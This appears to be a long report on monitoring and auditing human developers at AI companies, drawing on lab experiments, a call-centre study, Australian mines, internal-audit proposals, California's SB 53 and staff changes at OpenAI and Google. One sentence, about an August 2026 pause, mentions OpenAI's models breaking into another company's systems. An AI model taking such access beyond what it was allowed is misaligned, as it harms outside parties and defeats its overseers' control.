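Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the treatments with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants from student pools of differing make-up. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs but, unlike Falk and Kosfeld, found that these were usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum.

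Both findings can hold at once, as an invented example with ten agents shows. Without a minimum, three agents give nothing and seven give 30 each, for an average of 21. A minimum of 10 forces the three up to 10. If the other seven respond by cutting their transfers to 20, the average falls to 17 and the principal loses by imposing the minimum. If they cut only to 28, the average rises to 22.6, and she gains even though seven of the ten agents gave less because of the control. She breaks even if the seven cut their transfers by just over 4 points each. With a minimum of 20, she would break even at a cut of between 8 and 9 points each.

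The result therefore depends on how many people would do almost nothing if left alone, and on how much the rest hold back when they are checked. An AI company that has hired carefully may have few such developers, in which case even mild resentment could outweigh the gain from checking. But few companies know the proportion, and deadline pressure probably changes it from month to month.

The replicators changed how they described their results. In an earlier draft, *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010), Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer wrote that their findings, from three repetitions with 364 participants, "largely conflict" with the original. They had mainly observed small hidden costs, which led to relationships with little trust. By publication they had added a fourth repetition and put more emphasis on the existence of hidden costs. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, records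 the outcome as "mixed" in its replication catalogue entry, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, and lists no other replication.

Falk and Kosfeld had also given people a questionnaire asking how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the same questionnaire and got similar answers, although their participants had behaved differently from the original ones when playing for money. To find out why, the researchers ran the game again with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. This time the hidden costs significantly outweighed the benefits of control.

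People may therefore react more strongly to control when nothing is at stake than when their choices cost them money. This could be partly because it is easy to be generous with worthless points, which leaves more generosity to withdraw. So a company that surveys its developers about a proposed monitoring scheme should expect them to object more than their later behaviour would justify.

However, the flat-fee version may be the better guide to one part of a developer's job, volunteering concerns. His salary stays the same whether he spends ten minutes telling a safety colleague about a strange training run or keeps quiet. Completing a long set of tests before a deadline is closer to playing for money, because doing so can lose him a bonus or a good review. If so, monitoring would do little harm to the required tests but more to the informal conversations. Nobody has tested this, and raising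 a concern that might stop a release would demand much more of him than a ten-minute conversation.

The economist Bruno Frey suggested that stricter monitoring is less likely to backfire when the employee works remotely, because there is less personal bond to damage. By that reasoning, an overseer who hears things because developers like her risks more when she starts checking logs than a more distant overseer does. Some companies might do better to have someone else check the logs.

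### A call centre that varied its checks

Laboratory games last about an hour, but *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) studied employees in their normal jobs at a company that raised donations by telephone. The company paid its callers more when they reported more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some. It caught some of the false pledges by calling the supposed donors back.

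For the experiment, the company made more of these calls than its staff knew about and told the call centres about only some of the false pledges it found. When it told them about few, callers had reason to believe that the company was checking less, but Nagin and colleagues could still see how many false pledges each caller had reported. This avoided the usual problem with measuring misconduct, which is that fewer checks also find less of it.

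Economists often assume that employees are what Nagin and colleagues call "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever the benefit exceeds the expected cost. A significant fraction of the callers did behave this way, reporting more false pledges when checking appeared to fall, but a substantial proportion did not respond. Those who took advantage of the change tended to think that the company treated its employees unfairly or did not care about them.

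This is evidence against strong crowding out. If callers had cheated mainly because they resented the checks, they should have cheated less when checks became less frequent, but overall they cheated more. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a company first introduces monitoring, because the callers were already used to call-backs and nobody announced a new policy that they could have taken as an insult.

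The link with employees' opinions also has more than one possible explanation. Bad treatment may make people feel entitled to cheat, or people inclined to cheat may think poorly of their employer, perhaps because it has caught them before. Nagin and colleagues varied the checks but could not vary how fairly callers felt treated, so only the effect of the checks comes from an experiment.

A false pledge is the call-centre situation most like a skipped test, because the employee knows the truth, gains by hiding it, and leaves evidence that another person can verify. The experiment therefore supports checking logs to see whether a test ran, much as the inspection game does. It also shows that people differ widely in how they respond. The developer in the game always skips the test if checks are rare enough, whereas many real callers did not change their behaviour when checks became rarer.

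A charity can tolerate a mixture like that because a few invented pledges cost it only a little money. But if an AI company has 40 releases a year, each under a different developer, and one developer in ten skips tests when he thinks nobody is looking, around four releases will go out with tests missing, and the company won't know which. Those four models are no safer because the other 36 developers were honest. AI developers may also have more reason to cut corners than the callers had, since many hold shares in the company and a successful launch can be worth far more to them than a few extra pledges were to the callers.

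Nagin and colleagues measured a form of cheating, so their experiment cannot show whether callers who felt watched became less helpful in other ways, such as by no longer mentioning a faulty script or a donor's complaint. A safety team would also want to know whether monitoring changes what people report without being asked.

### Audits and trust in Australian mines

Mining companies depend heavily on reports from miners, who are often the first to see that a roof is unstable or a machine is faulty. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied 13 Australian mines owned by two companies. The companies helped choose the mines so that the sample included both leaders and laggards. The researchers visited each mine for two days and interviewed 151 people in all, about half of them managers, along with 12 people at the companies'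 head offices.

Under "management-based regulation", a firm writes its own plan for controlling a risk, and a regulator or the head office then checks how well the plan works. AI companies' safety frameworks work this way. Gunningham and Sinclair contrast this approach with a rule that fixes the height of a guardrail, which an inspector can enforce with a tape measure whether or not he trusts the owner. A management plan leaves much more to the judgement of the people who carry it out, so it matters more whether they want it to succeed.

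One of the companies, called Minerals Inc in the study, had introduced common safety standards about seven years earlier, backed by audits, reporting requirements, an electronic database and a programme in which staff observed how others worked. Its safety record improved, and some of its mines won industry awards. But when Gunningham and Sinclair ranked five of its mines by audit results and safety statistics, the worst performed twice as badly as the best, even though all five had the same standards and audits.

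Mistrust between workers and managers was very high at the three lowest-ranked mines and much lower at the top two. Workers at the low-trust mines were less likely to report incidents because they feared managers would use the reports against them. Some ignored safety procedures they thought existed to protect management. Workers also avoided discussing safety with managers and resisted the observation programme.

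Much of this mistrust predated the audits. The industry had a long history of strikes, lockouts and fatal disasters, and companies had more recently weakened the unions by moving workers to individual contracts. At isolated mines, where people often spent their whole careers, older miners told younger ones about past incidents. Managers changed often at the mines with the worst relations, which left little time to build trust. The study therefore shows that audits worked worse where there was already little goodwill, but not that audits destroyed it.

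The lowest managers underground, known as deputies, were responsible for the daily safety of their crews. Senior managers rarely saw the night shifts and relied on the deputies to tell them what was happening. Most deputies had once been crew members and still spent nearly all day with the crews, and many were unsure whether they counted as workers or management. Several said that a supervisor had humiliated them for a safety decision that slowed production. Knowing that either their managers or their crews might criticize them, many deputies avoided the safety system or followed it only superficially.

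A safety employee who sits with a product team is in much the same position as a mine deputy. Gunningham and Sinclair found that fear of losing friends, and of getting no support from superiors, was enough to keep deputies quiet, even without the favours between deputy and crew that Tirole would look for. The mines with better records also had trouble with their deputies, but they had put more effort into training them, gave them more responsibility and backed their decisions. At an AI company, safety staff will probably watch closely how executives treat the first colleague who delays an important launch.

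Middle managers could also block the system. Some thought it was paper shuffling with little relevance to the coalface, and most considered production their real job. At some mines, many of the corrective actions that followed from safety checks were overdue. Some managers refused to report these actions because they saw the requirement as an attempt to control them. This is the study's closest example of crowding out, since these managers objected to losing their independence, as Falk and Kosfeld's agents had. A few also held back information because having it gave them power.

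The second company, which the study calls Coal Company, took the opposite approach and left the mines it bought to manage safety themselves, without common standards or audits from head office. When it later tried to centralise, it had difficulty changing what the mines did. Leaving them alone had not produced a shared commitment to safety that head office could draw on. Australian law already required mines in some states to have safety management systems, but Gunningham and Sinclair conclude that the legal requirement could not change behaviour at a site whose culture did not support it. The European and Californian rules that require AI companies to write safety frameworks may also fail to change behaviour, particularly at companies that write one only because they have to.

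### How far to trust the mining evidence

With only five mines, the result could be chance. If three of them have low trust and the ranking is random, those three will fill the bottom three places one time in ten. The accidents could also cause the mistrust, since workers at a mine with many accidents have good reason to distrust its managers. Or poor managers could cause both.

Workers at low-trust mines reported fewer incidents, so those mines' statistics probably looked better than they should have. The true gap between the mines may therefore have been wider than the ranking suggests, which would strengthen the study's finding. Safety staff at an AI company could be misled in the same way by a team that reports no problems, since the team may be careful or may have stopped talking to them.

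Other evidence from mining supports a similar conclusion. In 2006, a rockfall at the Beaconsfield gold mine in Tasmania killed one miner and trapped two others for two weeks. Gunningham and Sinclair report in *A Cluster of Mistrust* that the official investigation described an atmosphere of mistrust that had undermined safety reporting before the rockfall. But investigators who know a disaster has happened are likely to find fault with whatever came before it, and nobody investigates mines that have the same atmosphere but no rockfall.

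Harsher enforcement from outside did not solve the problem. The government inspectorate in New South Wales had traditionally advised mines and tried to persuade them to improve, but political pressure after a disaster pushed it towards prosecution. In *Regulation and the role of trust*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) concluded from their fieldwork that persuasion can lead to the capture of inspectors and that a tough approach can be equally counterproductive. Inspectors and mines deal with each other regularly, so a prosecution affects later visits.

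The publisher's summary of *Managing Mining Hazards*, a book on the same themes, makes a moderate version of the claim, that audits, reporting and monitoring will be "fully effective" only when trust, commitment and engagement support them. Audits may still be partly effective without trust, and Minerals Inc's overall improvement suggests that they can be. A company with poor relations between its developers and its safety staff therefore has no reason to stop checking while it tries to repair those relations.

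What might repair them is less certain. Gunningham and Sinclair draw on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more likely to follow rules if they think those who make and apply them are fair and honest, and if they have had a chance to take part. The callers in Nagin and colleagues' study fit this pattern. A safety team could, for example, let developers help decide which tests a release needs, and then check the logs of every release.

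Developers at AI companies differ from miners in ways that make trust both easier and harder to rely on. Their industry doesn't have a century of industrial conflict in its past, and skilled engineers can usually find another job, so they have less to fear from speaking up. Many come from academic research, where people expect colleagues to criticise their work. But miners failed to report hazards that endangered the miners themselves. If mistrust can keep people quiet about dangers to themselves, it could more easily keep developers quiet about risks that would mostly affect other people.

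Mining companies also get regular feedback, because falls and strains happen often enough to show which mines are dangerous, even though explosions are rare. An AI company can count late tests and reported faults, but it cannot rank its teams by how many catastrophes they have had. It could have a poor reporting culture for years without an accident revealing it.

### No equivalent study of AI companies

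No published study of an AI company appears to vary how often safety staff check developers, or to compare reporting between high-trust and low-trust teams. Company documents describe channels for raising concerns but give little information about how many people use them or what makes people stop.

A company could run such a study on itself. It might choose at random which teams receive a full review of their test logs for six months, then compare how many concerns the reviewed and unreviewed teams volunteer. If the reviewed teams volunteered fewer, the result would be hard to interpret, because the reviews might have found the same problems first. It would be better to count only concerns that the logs could not have revealed, such as doubts about whether a test still measures what it should. Even then, the company would have few teams to compare, and developers who knew about the experiment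 might behave well until it was over.

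## A proposal for internal audit at AI companies

AI companies pay outside firms to test particular models and to certify their computer security, but there is little sign that anyone independent checks whether a whole company follows its own safety framework. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving that job to an internal audit unit, the third line in the three lines model. The paper makes the fullest case for monitoring inside AI companies. It bases its design on auditing standards and other industries' experience, and does not report a trial.

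The chief audit executive, who heads the unit, ranks the company's risks and plans what to examine, usually for the next 12 months. The board approves the plan. Auditors check whether each control is well designed and then whether it works in practice. They send their findings to management and the board, and later check that someone has fixed any problems. In one hypothetical example, routine deletion erases the logs of an incident before anyone can investigate it, so the auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days.

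In the skipped-test example, the safety colleague checks whether the developer ran the tests for Friday's release. An internal auditor would check whether the safety colleague actually pulls the logs, and whether her objections have ever delayed a release.

### What to audit

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model itself, of the systems around it, and of the people who make decisions about it.

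| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal what the model can do, and whether filters block harmful output | Fast, as people find new ways round the safeguards | High; can hold up a release | Theft of the model |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium | How often attacks on the model succeed |
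| Governance | Who decides on releases, what they know, whether objections reach the board | Slowly | Low | Whether the technical controls work |

A company that wanted a cheap, clean report would choose governance audits alone, since these consist mostly of interviews and reading documents. Gomez and colleagues warn against this with the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that had a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities. Auditing all three levels is the most reliable and most expensive option.

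Some of the proposed checks are quite simple. An auditor can compare the digital fingerprint of the model that safety staff tested with that of the released model, to find out whether the developer changed the model after the tests. The auditor can also search the minutes of the board and its risk committee for any release that went ahead despite an unresolved objection.

Other checks take a lot of work. A sample audit plan in the paper sets aside 100 days for the company's tests of cyberattack capability, 100 for its safety filters and 80 for its incident response. The total, 280 days, is more than one auditor can work in a year.

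### Who the auditors are

In-house auditors know the company, can follow a repair over several years and don't need to take confidential information outside the company. However, outsiders may see internal audit as "marking one's own homework". People who understand both AI and auditing are also rare. If the company recruits an auditor from its safety team, she may end up checking controls she helped to design, so Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period first.

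An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works and needs access to very sensitive material. It may also want to sell consulting services to the same client. The British online bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit unit in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture in which the company employs a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when she needs them. She can keep the most sensitive evidence to herself and have the specialists work from her answers to their questions. The drawback is that it can become unclear who is responsible for a finding when two groups share the work.

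In all these arrangements, the unit should report directly to the board, stay separate from product and safety teams, and have no incentives tied to developing or releasing models. This would weaken the collusion that Tirole described, because a developer's recommendation is worth less to an auditor whose career doesn't depend on the developer's managers. But shares in the company would still give an auditor a reason to keep quiet, so AI companies would have to pay auditors differently from most of their colleagues. How well the reporting line works also depends on the board. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge Schuett's concern that real independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company still led by its founders.

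### How often to audit

Across industries, auditors normally examine high-risk areas every year, moderate ones every one to two years and low-risk ones every two to three. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, which means about three releases between annual audits. AI companies also change quickly. Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and new teams may not follow the procedures that auditors approved the year before.

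Quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries. An audit can last several weeks, and the staff who must give interviews and find documents for it are often the people who keep the model safe. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and for the period after a serious incident. They also suggest rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, or about half the time between two releases. A rapid review could therefore influence the next model, but not one that is about to be released.

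Continuous auditing, in which software collects and checks evidence automatically, is faster and takes less staff time. But the software is expensive to build, gathers sensitive data in one place, and also needs to be checked.

An audit plan approved by the board commits the company in advance to auditing, which the overseer in the inspection game could not do. Managers cannot quietly drop the plan when a year of audits has found nothing. But if developers know exactly which month the auditors will come, they also know when nobody will be looking. Auditing some releases at random would avoid this.

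### Bodies that could refuse a deployment

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed two bodies to supervise internal deployment. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test each highly advanced system before employees started using it, limit access, and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether the company could use the system and, if so, who could use it and for what. Unlike internal audit, the board could refuse permission. It could also review daily use, audit permissions, and ask for an outside assessment.

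This would give the board a power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. Stix and colleagues would fill the board with independent experts or, if a system became a matter of national security, with government officials. They admit that an external board can fail, since others may have the authority to disband or overrule it, and they cite OpenAI's history. If the company appoints the experts, it can also choose people who are unlikely to refuse.

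The deployment team would be judging its own work, because it would both install the restrictions on a system and tell the board whether they were adequate. Internal audit could correct this weakness.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, dealt with that problem by giving the two jobs to separate teams. She imagined that the US government had taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. In her project, an internal audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and that the rules worked. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe before each new stage of training or use.

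Hastings-Woodhouse based the separation on a 1983 US National Research Council report that dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals. Deciding what to do about a risk involves value judgements, while estimating the risk should not, and people who do both may adjust the estimate to suit the decision. The council wanted a clear distinction between the tasks but didn't recommend separate staff, who might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thought the stakes justified separate teams and suggested weekly meetings to keep them in touch. As she conceded, nobody has an established method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so even a completely independent risk-monitoring team could get it badly wrong.

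Her audit team could also hear complaints, which would give it some of the information that people volunteer in a trust-based relationship. She models this on a procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three people, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. In her version, a representative could argue the case to keep the complainant anonymous.

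The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would get its powers from an act of Congress, and the single national project it oversees would face no domestic competitors. An oversight body inside an AI company has neither advantage. Executives can usually change its rules, and they have a reason to do so whenever a rival is about to release a better model.

### A test in India

A body with the power to refuse a release can use it only if the company consults that body. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a response to the British government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) explained that the board reviewed models above agreed capability thresholds before their first release or their use in a product. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model the board had reviewed.

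The Indian outlet Madhyamam, citing a New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention it at a board meeting, and Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

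The public record was confusing for years. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered Bing's erratic chatbot, "Sydney", months before it became notorious in February 2023. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that its Indian tests had begun in late 2020 and used "earlier models". It also denied to the *New York Times* that GPT-4 was involved, and admitted its involvement only after the New Yorker's article appeared, according to Madhyamam.

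Microsoft's admission makes the central fact fairly certain, but Altman's role is less clear. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, according to Windows Central. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. If so, Altman may have had nothing to disclose. But if OpenAI advised against the test, somebody there knew that Microsoft was considering it.

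The Deployment Safety Board included people from two companies and reviewed models before release, but apparently nothing prevented Microsoft, which already had the model, from releasing it without the board's review. Directors who might have intervened relied on what the chief executive chose to tell them.

Internal auditors could easily have found the problem by comparing a list of the models that users were talking to with a list of the board's approvals. Gomez and colleagues name a release without the required safety approval as a reason for an unscheduled review. But auditors would have found the problem only after users in India had started talking to the chatbot, and OpenAI's auditors would have had no right to inspect Microsoft's systems. To prevent the test, the two companies would have needed a technical lock that only the board could open.

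### Enforced self-regulation

If the reports are right, the test went ahead despite objections from people at OpenAI. Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) proposed a legal duty that would apply when managers overrule their own compliance staff. Under his scheme, each company writes its own safety rules, and a regulator approves them or sends them back as too weak. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, and the company employs an independent group to enforce them. Government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough, partly by counting the offenders the company has disciplined.

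If managers overrule the compliance group, its director must tell the regulator and is criminally liable if she doesn't. Braithwaite mentioned a weaker alternative, in which the group reports such cases to the board or to a committee of outside directors. The internal audit that Gomez and colleagues describe resembles this alternative.

Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, and a colleague had interviewed more than 200 senior executives at 50 multinational companies. He thought company inspectors could find much more than government inspectors. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week each time, a total of at least 30 inspector-days a year. The government sent one inspector for one day a year and gave notice.

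Insiders also knew where to look for evidence of fraud. One medical director suspected that a scientist had run only 10 of the 100 required trials of a drug and invented the rest. He could quietly check how many animals and how much of the drug the scientist had used. A safety employee could similarly check computing records to see whether a developer had made as many attempts at a test as he claimed.

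The duty to report greatly changes the compliance director's incentives, at least in theory. Suppose the executives would give her favours worth 20 for keeping quiet, and she would lose goodwill worth 10 by reporting them. Without the duty, she does better by keeping quiet. With it, if she would lose 200 from a conviction for not reporting, she does better by reporting when the chance of discovery is above 15%. The duty may also protect her relations with the executives, because she can truthfully say she has no choice.

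It applies only once managers have overruled her, so executives could avoid it by pressuring her earlier. If she expresses a "concern" about Friday's release but never formally objects, there is nothing to overrule or report. Executives could also appoint a director who rarely objects. Braithwaite's government inspectors should notice a compliance group that never disciplines anyone, but the number of employees disciplined is a poor measure of toughness. Judging the group by that number would reward what is easy to count, like the bonus for completed checks in Holmström and Milgrom's model, and might lead the group to punish minor offences while missing serious ones.

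The scheme could also damage the access that makes company inspectors useful. A compliance officer at an American drug company told Braithwaite that employees answered government inspectors' questions and volunteered nothing, but told the company's own inspectors everything because they were "part of the same family". Employees may become more guarded if the compliance group has a direct line to the regulator. The damage should be limited, because the duty covers decisions by managers and not everything a developer admits. Braithwaite also doubted that employees felt this kinship, and a production manager in Guatemala described the inspectors from headquarters to him as "a pain in the ass".

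### What the law requires

AI companies already write their own safety rules, as Braithwaite wanted, but current law contains only parts of the rest of his scheme. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring internal audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, a company that signs the code must make someone responsible for assessing how well it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can decide who does the work and how to organise it. The code also includes the independence and incentives of risk staff in its description of a healthy risk culture, making it one of the few rules to address why an overseer would do the job well.

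California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it, but the law doesn't require an audit unit or specify whom the overseers should report to. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This is similar to Braithwaite's idea of making a company's own rules enforceable, except that no regulator has to approve the rules first, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

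SB 53 also protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for telling California's Attorney General about a serious danger to the public. It must also give them an anonymous internal channel and share what they report with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Braithwaite's compliance director would have to report that managers had overruled her, but SB 53 doesn't require safety employees to report dangers. Its protections give them less to fear from reporting, but don't reduce the favours they could earn by keeping quiet.

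### The paperwork objection

Some managers at the Australian mines thought safety audits were paper shuffling, and AI developers could easily come to the same view. A company can write a policy, hold the required meetings and file the minutes, and an auditor who reads only these documents will find nothing wrong.

Gomez and colleagues argue that the value of an audit depends on what the auditors may see. Organisation charts and policies show what a company intends, and procedures and system documentation show whether its controls could work. To find out whether the controls do work, auditors need interviews, incident records and messages between staff, as well as logs and test results for technical controls. Without this evidence, they can confirm only that suitable policies exist. One test in the paper is to look for a documented case in which the safety framework stopped or substantially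 changed a decision. If a company has released a dozen models and has no such case, its framework may have little effect on its decisions.

Gomez and colleagues support the argument with the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where auditors who looked at actual practice found that people had systematically failed to follow the written procedures. This is good evidence that such auditors see more, but weaker evidence that they prevent accidents, because the official audit cited followed an in-flight accident in January 2024.

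Wider access also creates a security risk at an AI company, because an auditor's copy of the model or its defences could be stolen. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors examine the most sensitive material in a secure environment with no outside network connection, where they cannot copy anything and the company records what they do. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should state in their report that they can offer only limited assurance. That statement is honest, but it relies on directors to understand what "limited assurance" means and ask why the auditors could not offer more.

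Auditors can also test a control themselves instead of relying on records. A drug company quality manager whom Braithwaite interviewed suspected that his laboratory staff assumed any weak result was a mistake and recorded 100% instead. He occasionally slipped understrength samples into the batch to see whether they would report them. An AI company's auditors could submit a release with one test missing and see whether anyone stopped it. They would have to tell staff beforehand that such trials happen, since developers who discover a trap afterwards may be slower to admit the next real mistake.

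## Close to the developers or apart from them: OpenAI in 2024 and Google in 2026

Unlike internal auditors, most safety staff can't keep their distance from the teams they check, because they need the developers' models, computing power and explanations. Each company therefore has to decide how close to put them. In May 2024 OpenAI closed its best-known safety team and spread the work across its research groups. In 2026 Google instead moved about 90 people who assess AI risks out of Google DeepMind, the division that builds its Gemini models, and into the department that deals with governments. Critics thought both moves would weaken safety work.

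### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Company co-founder Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike led it. The team did research and had no power over releases, so closing it did not remove a check on developers. Its history mainly shows how a company divides scarce resources between safety and products.

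The team's best-known resource was the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, published in May 2024, describes this as 20% of the company's total. In its own announcement, OpenAI offered only 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. The difference is large if the company grows quickly. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023, it promised the team 20, which would be only 4% of the total once the company had 500.

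Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute". He added that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. On 17 May OpenAI said it was closing the team and "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

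Leike is a good witness because he knew how much computing power his team received. But his complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since the company could have planned to provide most of the computing power later in the four years. Other departures partly support his account. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. One of them, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. However, OpenAI had reportedly fired two of the eight over alleged leaks, and several had worked together and probably influenced each other's views.

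There is a reasonable case for the merger. Alignment researchers need the newest models to experiment on, and developers are more likely to use a safety method if a colleague helped invent it, while a separate team's work can go unused even when its papers are good.

Moving safety researchers into other groups risks giving them new managers with other goals. Suppose a company spreads 20 of them across five groups, and each group's manager has them spend a quarter of their time finishing a product. The company has lost the work of five safety researchers without closing a team or announcing a change. A separate team at least has a head, a staff list and a budget, so people can tell when it shrinks.

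### After the merger

OpenAI put another co-founder, John Schulman, in charge of its alignment research. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. He said that he was not leaving because of a lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to the work. His statement conflicts with Leike's account, but he may have been describing a different period or may have wanted to leave on good terms.

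OpenAI disbanded two other teams with related jobs. Miles Brundage, who led a group advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the company was disbanding the group. The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024 to promote the company's mission among staff and the public.

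No team directly replaced the Superalignment team. By 2026 OpenAI had separate heads of safety systems and preparedness, and an executive, Amelia Glaese, responsible for both research and safety. It had also dismissed three safety researchers, and it was disputing the report that it had disbanded its preparedness team.

The two-week pause in August 2026 is some evidence for combining the two responsibilities. An executive with authority over research can pause training runs, while the head of a separate safety team would probably have had to ask someone else to do it. But the pause came only after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, so it is only weak evidence that such an executive would stop work over a warning from her own staff.

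### Google's responsibility team

Google once made the same case for keeping safety teams close to developers. In April 2024 it moved the Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). But it had recently moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group, so even then it did not keep all its safety staff beside the developers.

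In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported a transfer in the opposite direction. A responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September for global affairs, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. The team may not be the same people who joined DeepMind in 2024. Its members assess the risks of Gemini, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* by Darth Sahara (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

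The transfer came during a wider change at DeepMind. On 5 August its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, handed the running of the division to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and became its chair. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, a Reuters report, linked the change to Google's effort to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because the model lagged behind rivals in tests. On 6 August Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several "non-technical" teams would move into Google's corporate structure.

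Reuters did not say whether the responsibility team was one of them. If it was, the label is odd, because measuring whether a model could help make a biological weapon is technical work. The label would also suggest that Google's leaders saw the team mainly as a policy group. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the restructuring.

DIGITIMES reported concerns inside Google that the team would lose some of its independence and find it harder to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, also listed access as a concern. Darth Sahara reported that Helen King, a DeepMind executive, gave assurances about access, computing power and headcount.

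Leike's experience is a reason to ask how anyone would check those assurances. Access is harder to measure than staff numbers, because a team may keep its formal right to test every model and still receive each one later than before. In the example of the Friday release, a safety colleague at the next desk may hear on Monday that the update is late. A safety colleague in global affairs may find out only when the model arrives on Thursday evening, and no log will record that she used to hear sooner.

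Distance can be worth that loss if it makes the overseer more honest. But her new managers may also have reasons to play down bad news. If the distant overseer in the earlier calculation therefore reports only 70% of what she finds, her total falls from 19 problems to 14. Global affairs staff have such reasons because they must persuade governments that Google can be trusted with powerful AI. A finding that Gemini could help an attacker would be awkward for a colleague arguing against a new safety law.

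The move could still have advantages. Managers in global affairs are not responsible for Gemini's launch date, so they have less reason than a product manager to resent a delay. They also know what regulators will ask and may want reliable answers before those meetings. Google (2026) says that its AI launches undergo expert review, and being outside DeepMind might help reviewers if they could delay a launch. Nothing published about the transfer indicates that the team has this power or a direct line to the board, which Gomez and colleagues would require of an independent auditor.

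| | OpenAI, 2024 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff affected | A team researching how to control future AI | About 90 people who assess Gemini's risks |
| New managers | Research leaders | Global affairs executives |
| Main risk | Product work takes over the researchers' time | The team learns less and its managers dislike bad publicity |
| Assurance | The earlier promise of computing power no longer had a team attached to it | Access, computing power and headcount |
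| What outsiders would need to know | How much time the researchers still spend on safety | How long before each release the team receives the model |

### The argument over insiders

Hassabis has given one of the clearest defences of working from within. When DeepMind negotiated with Google over its independence, he wanted safeguards that would hold even if the two sides didn't trust each other. Google refused, and he changed his mind. In remarks quoted in Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he told his biographer that a governance board would probably make the wrong choice under real pressure, and that a charter would fail too because nobody can set the right limits years in advance. He decided instead to build "real trust" with his colleagues by succeeding with them, so that he would have a say when a safety issue came up.

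Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, has a more practical reason for wanting experts inside AI companies. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said that getting safety work done within a company's competing constraints had become harder than deciding what work to do. He wanted the safety community to put less effort into extracting commitments from companies and more into building expert oversight. If he is right, experts who know those constraints firsthand will be more useful than outsiders writing demands.

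Insiders who object in an email or a memo also create a record that an auditor, director or court can find later, and the executive who receives the objection can no longer claim not to have known. But the record is useful only if somebody with power reads it, and an insider who raises every concern in conversation doesn't create one.

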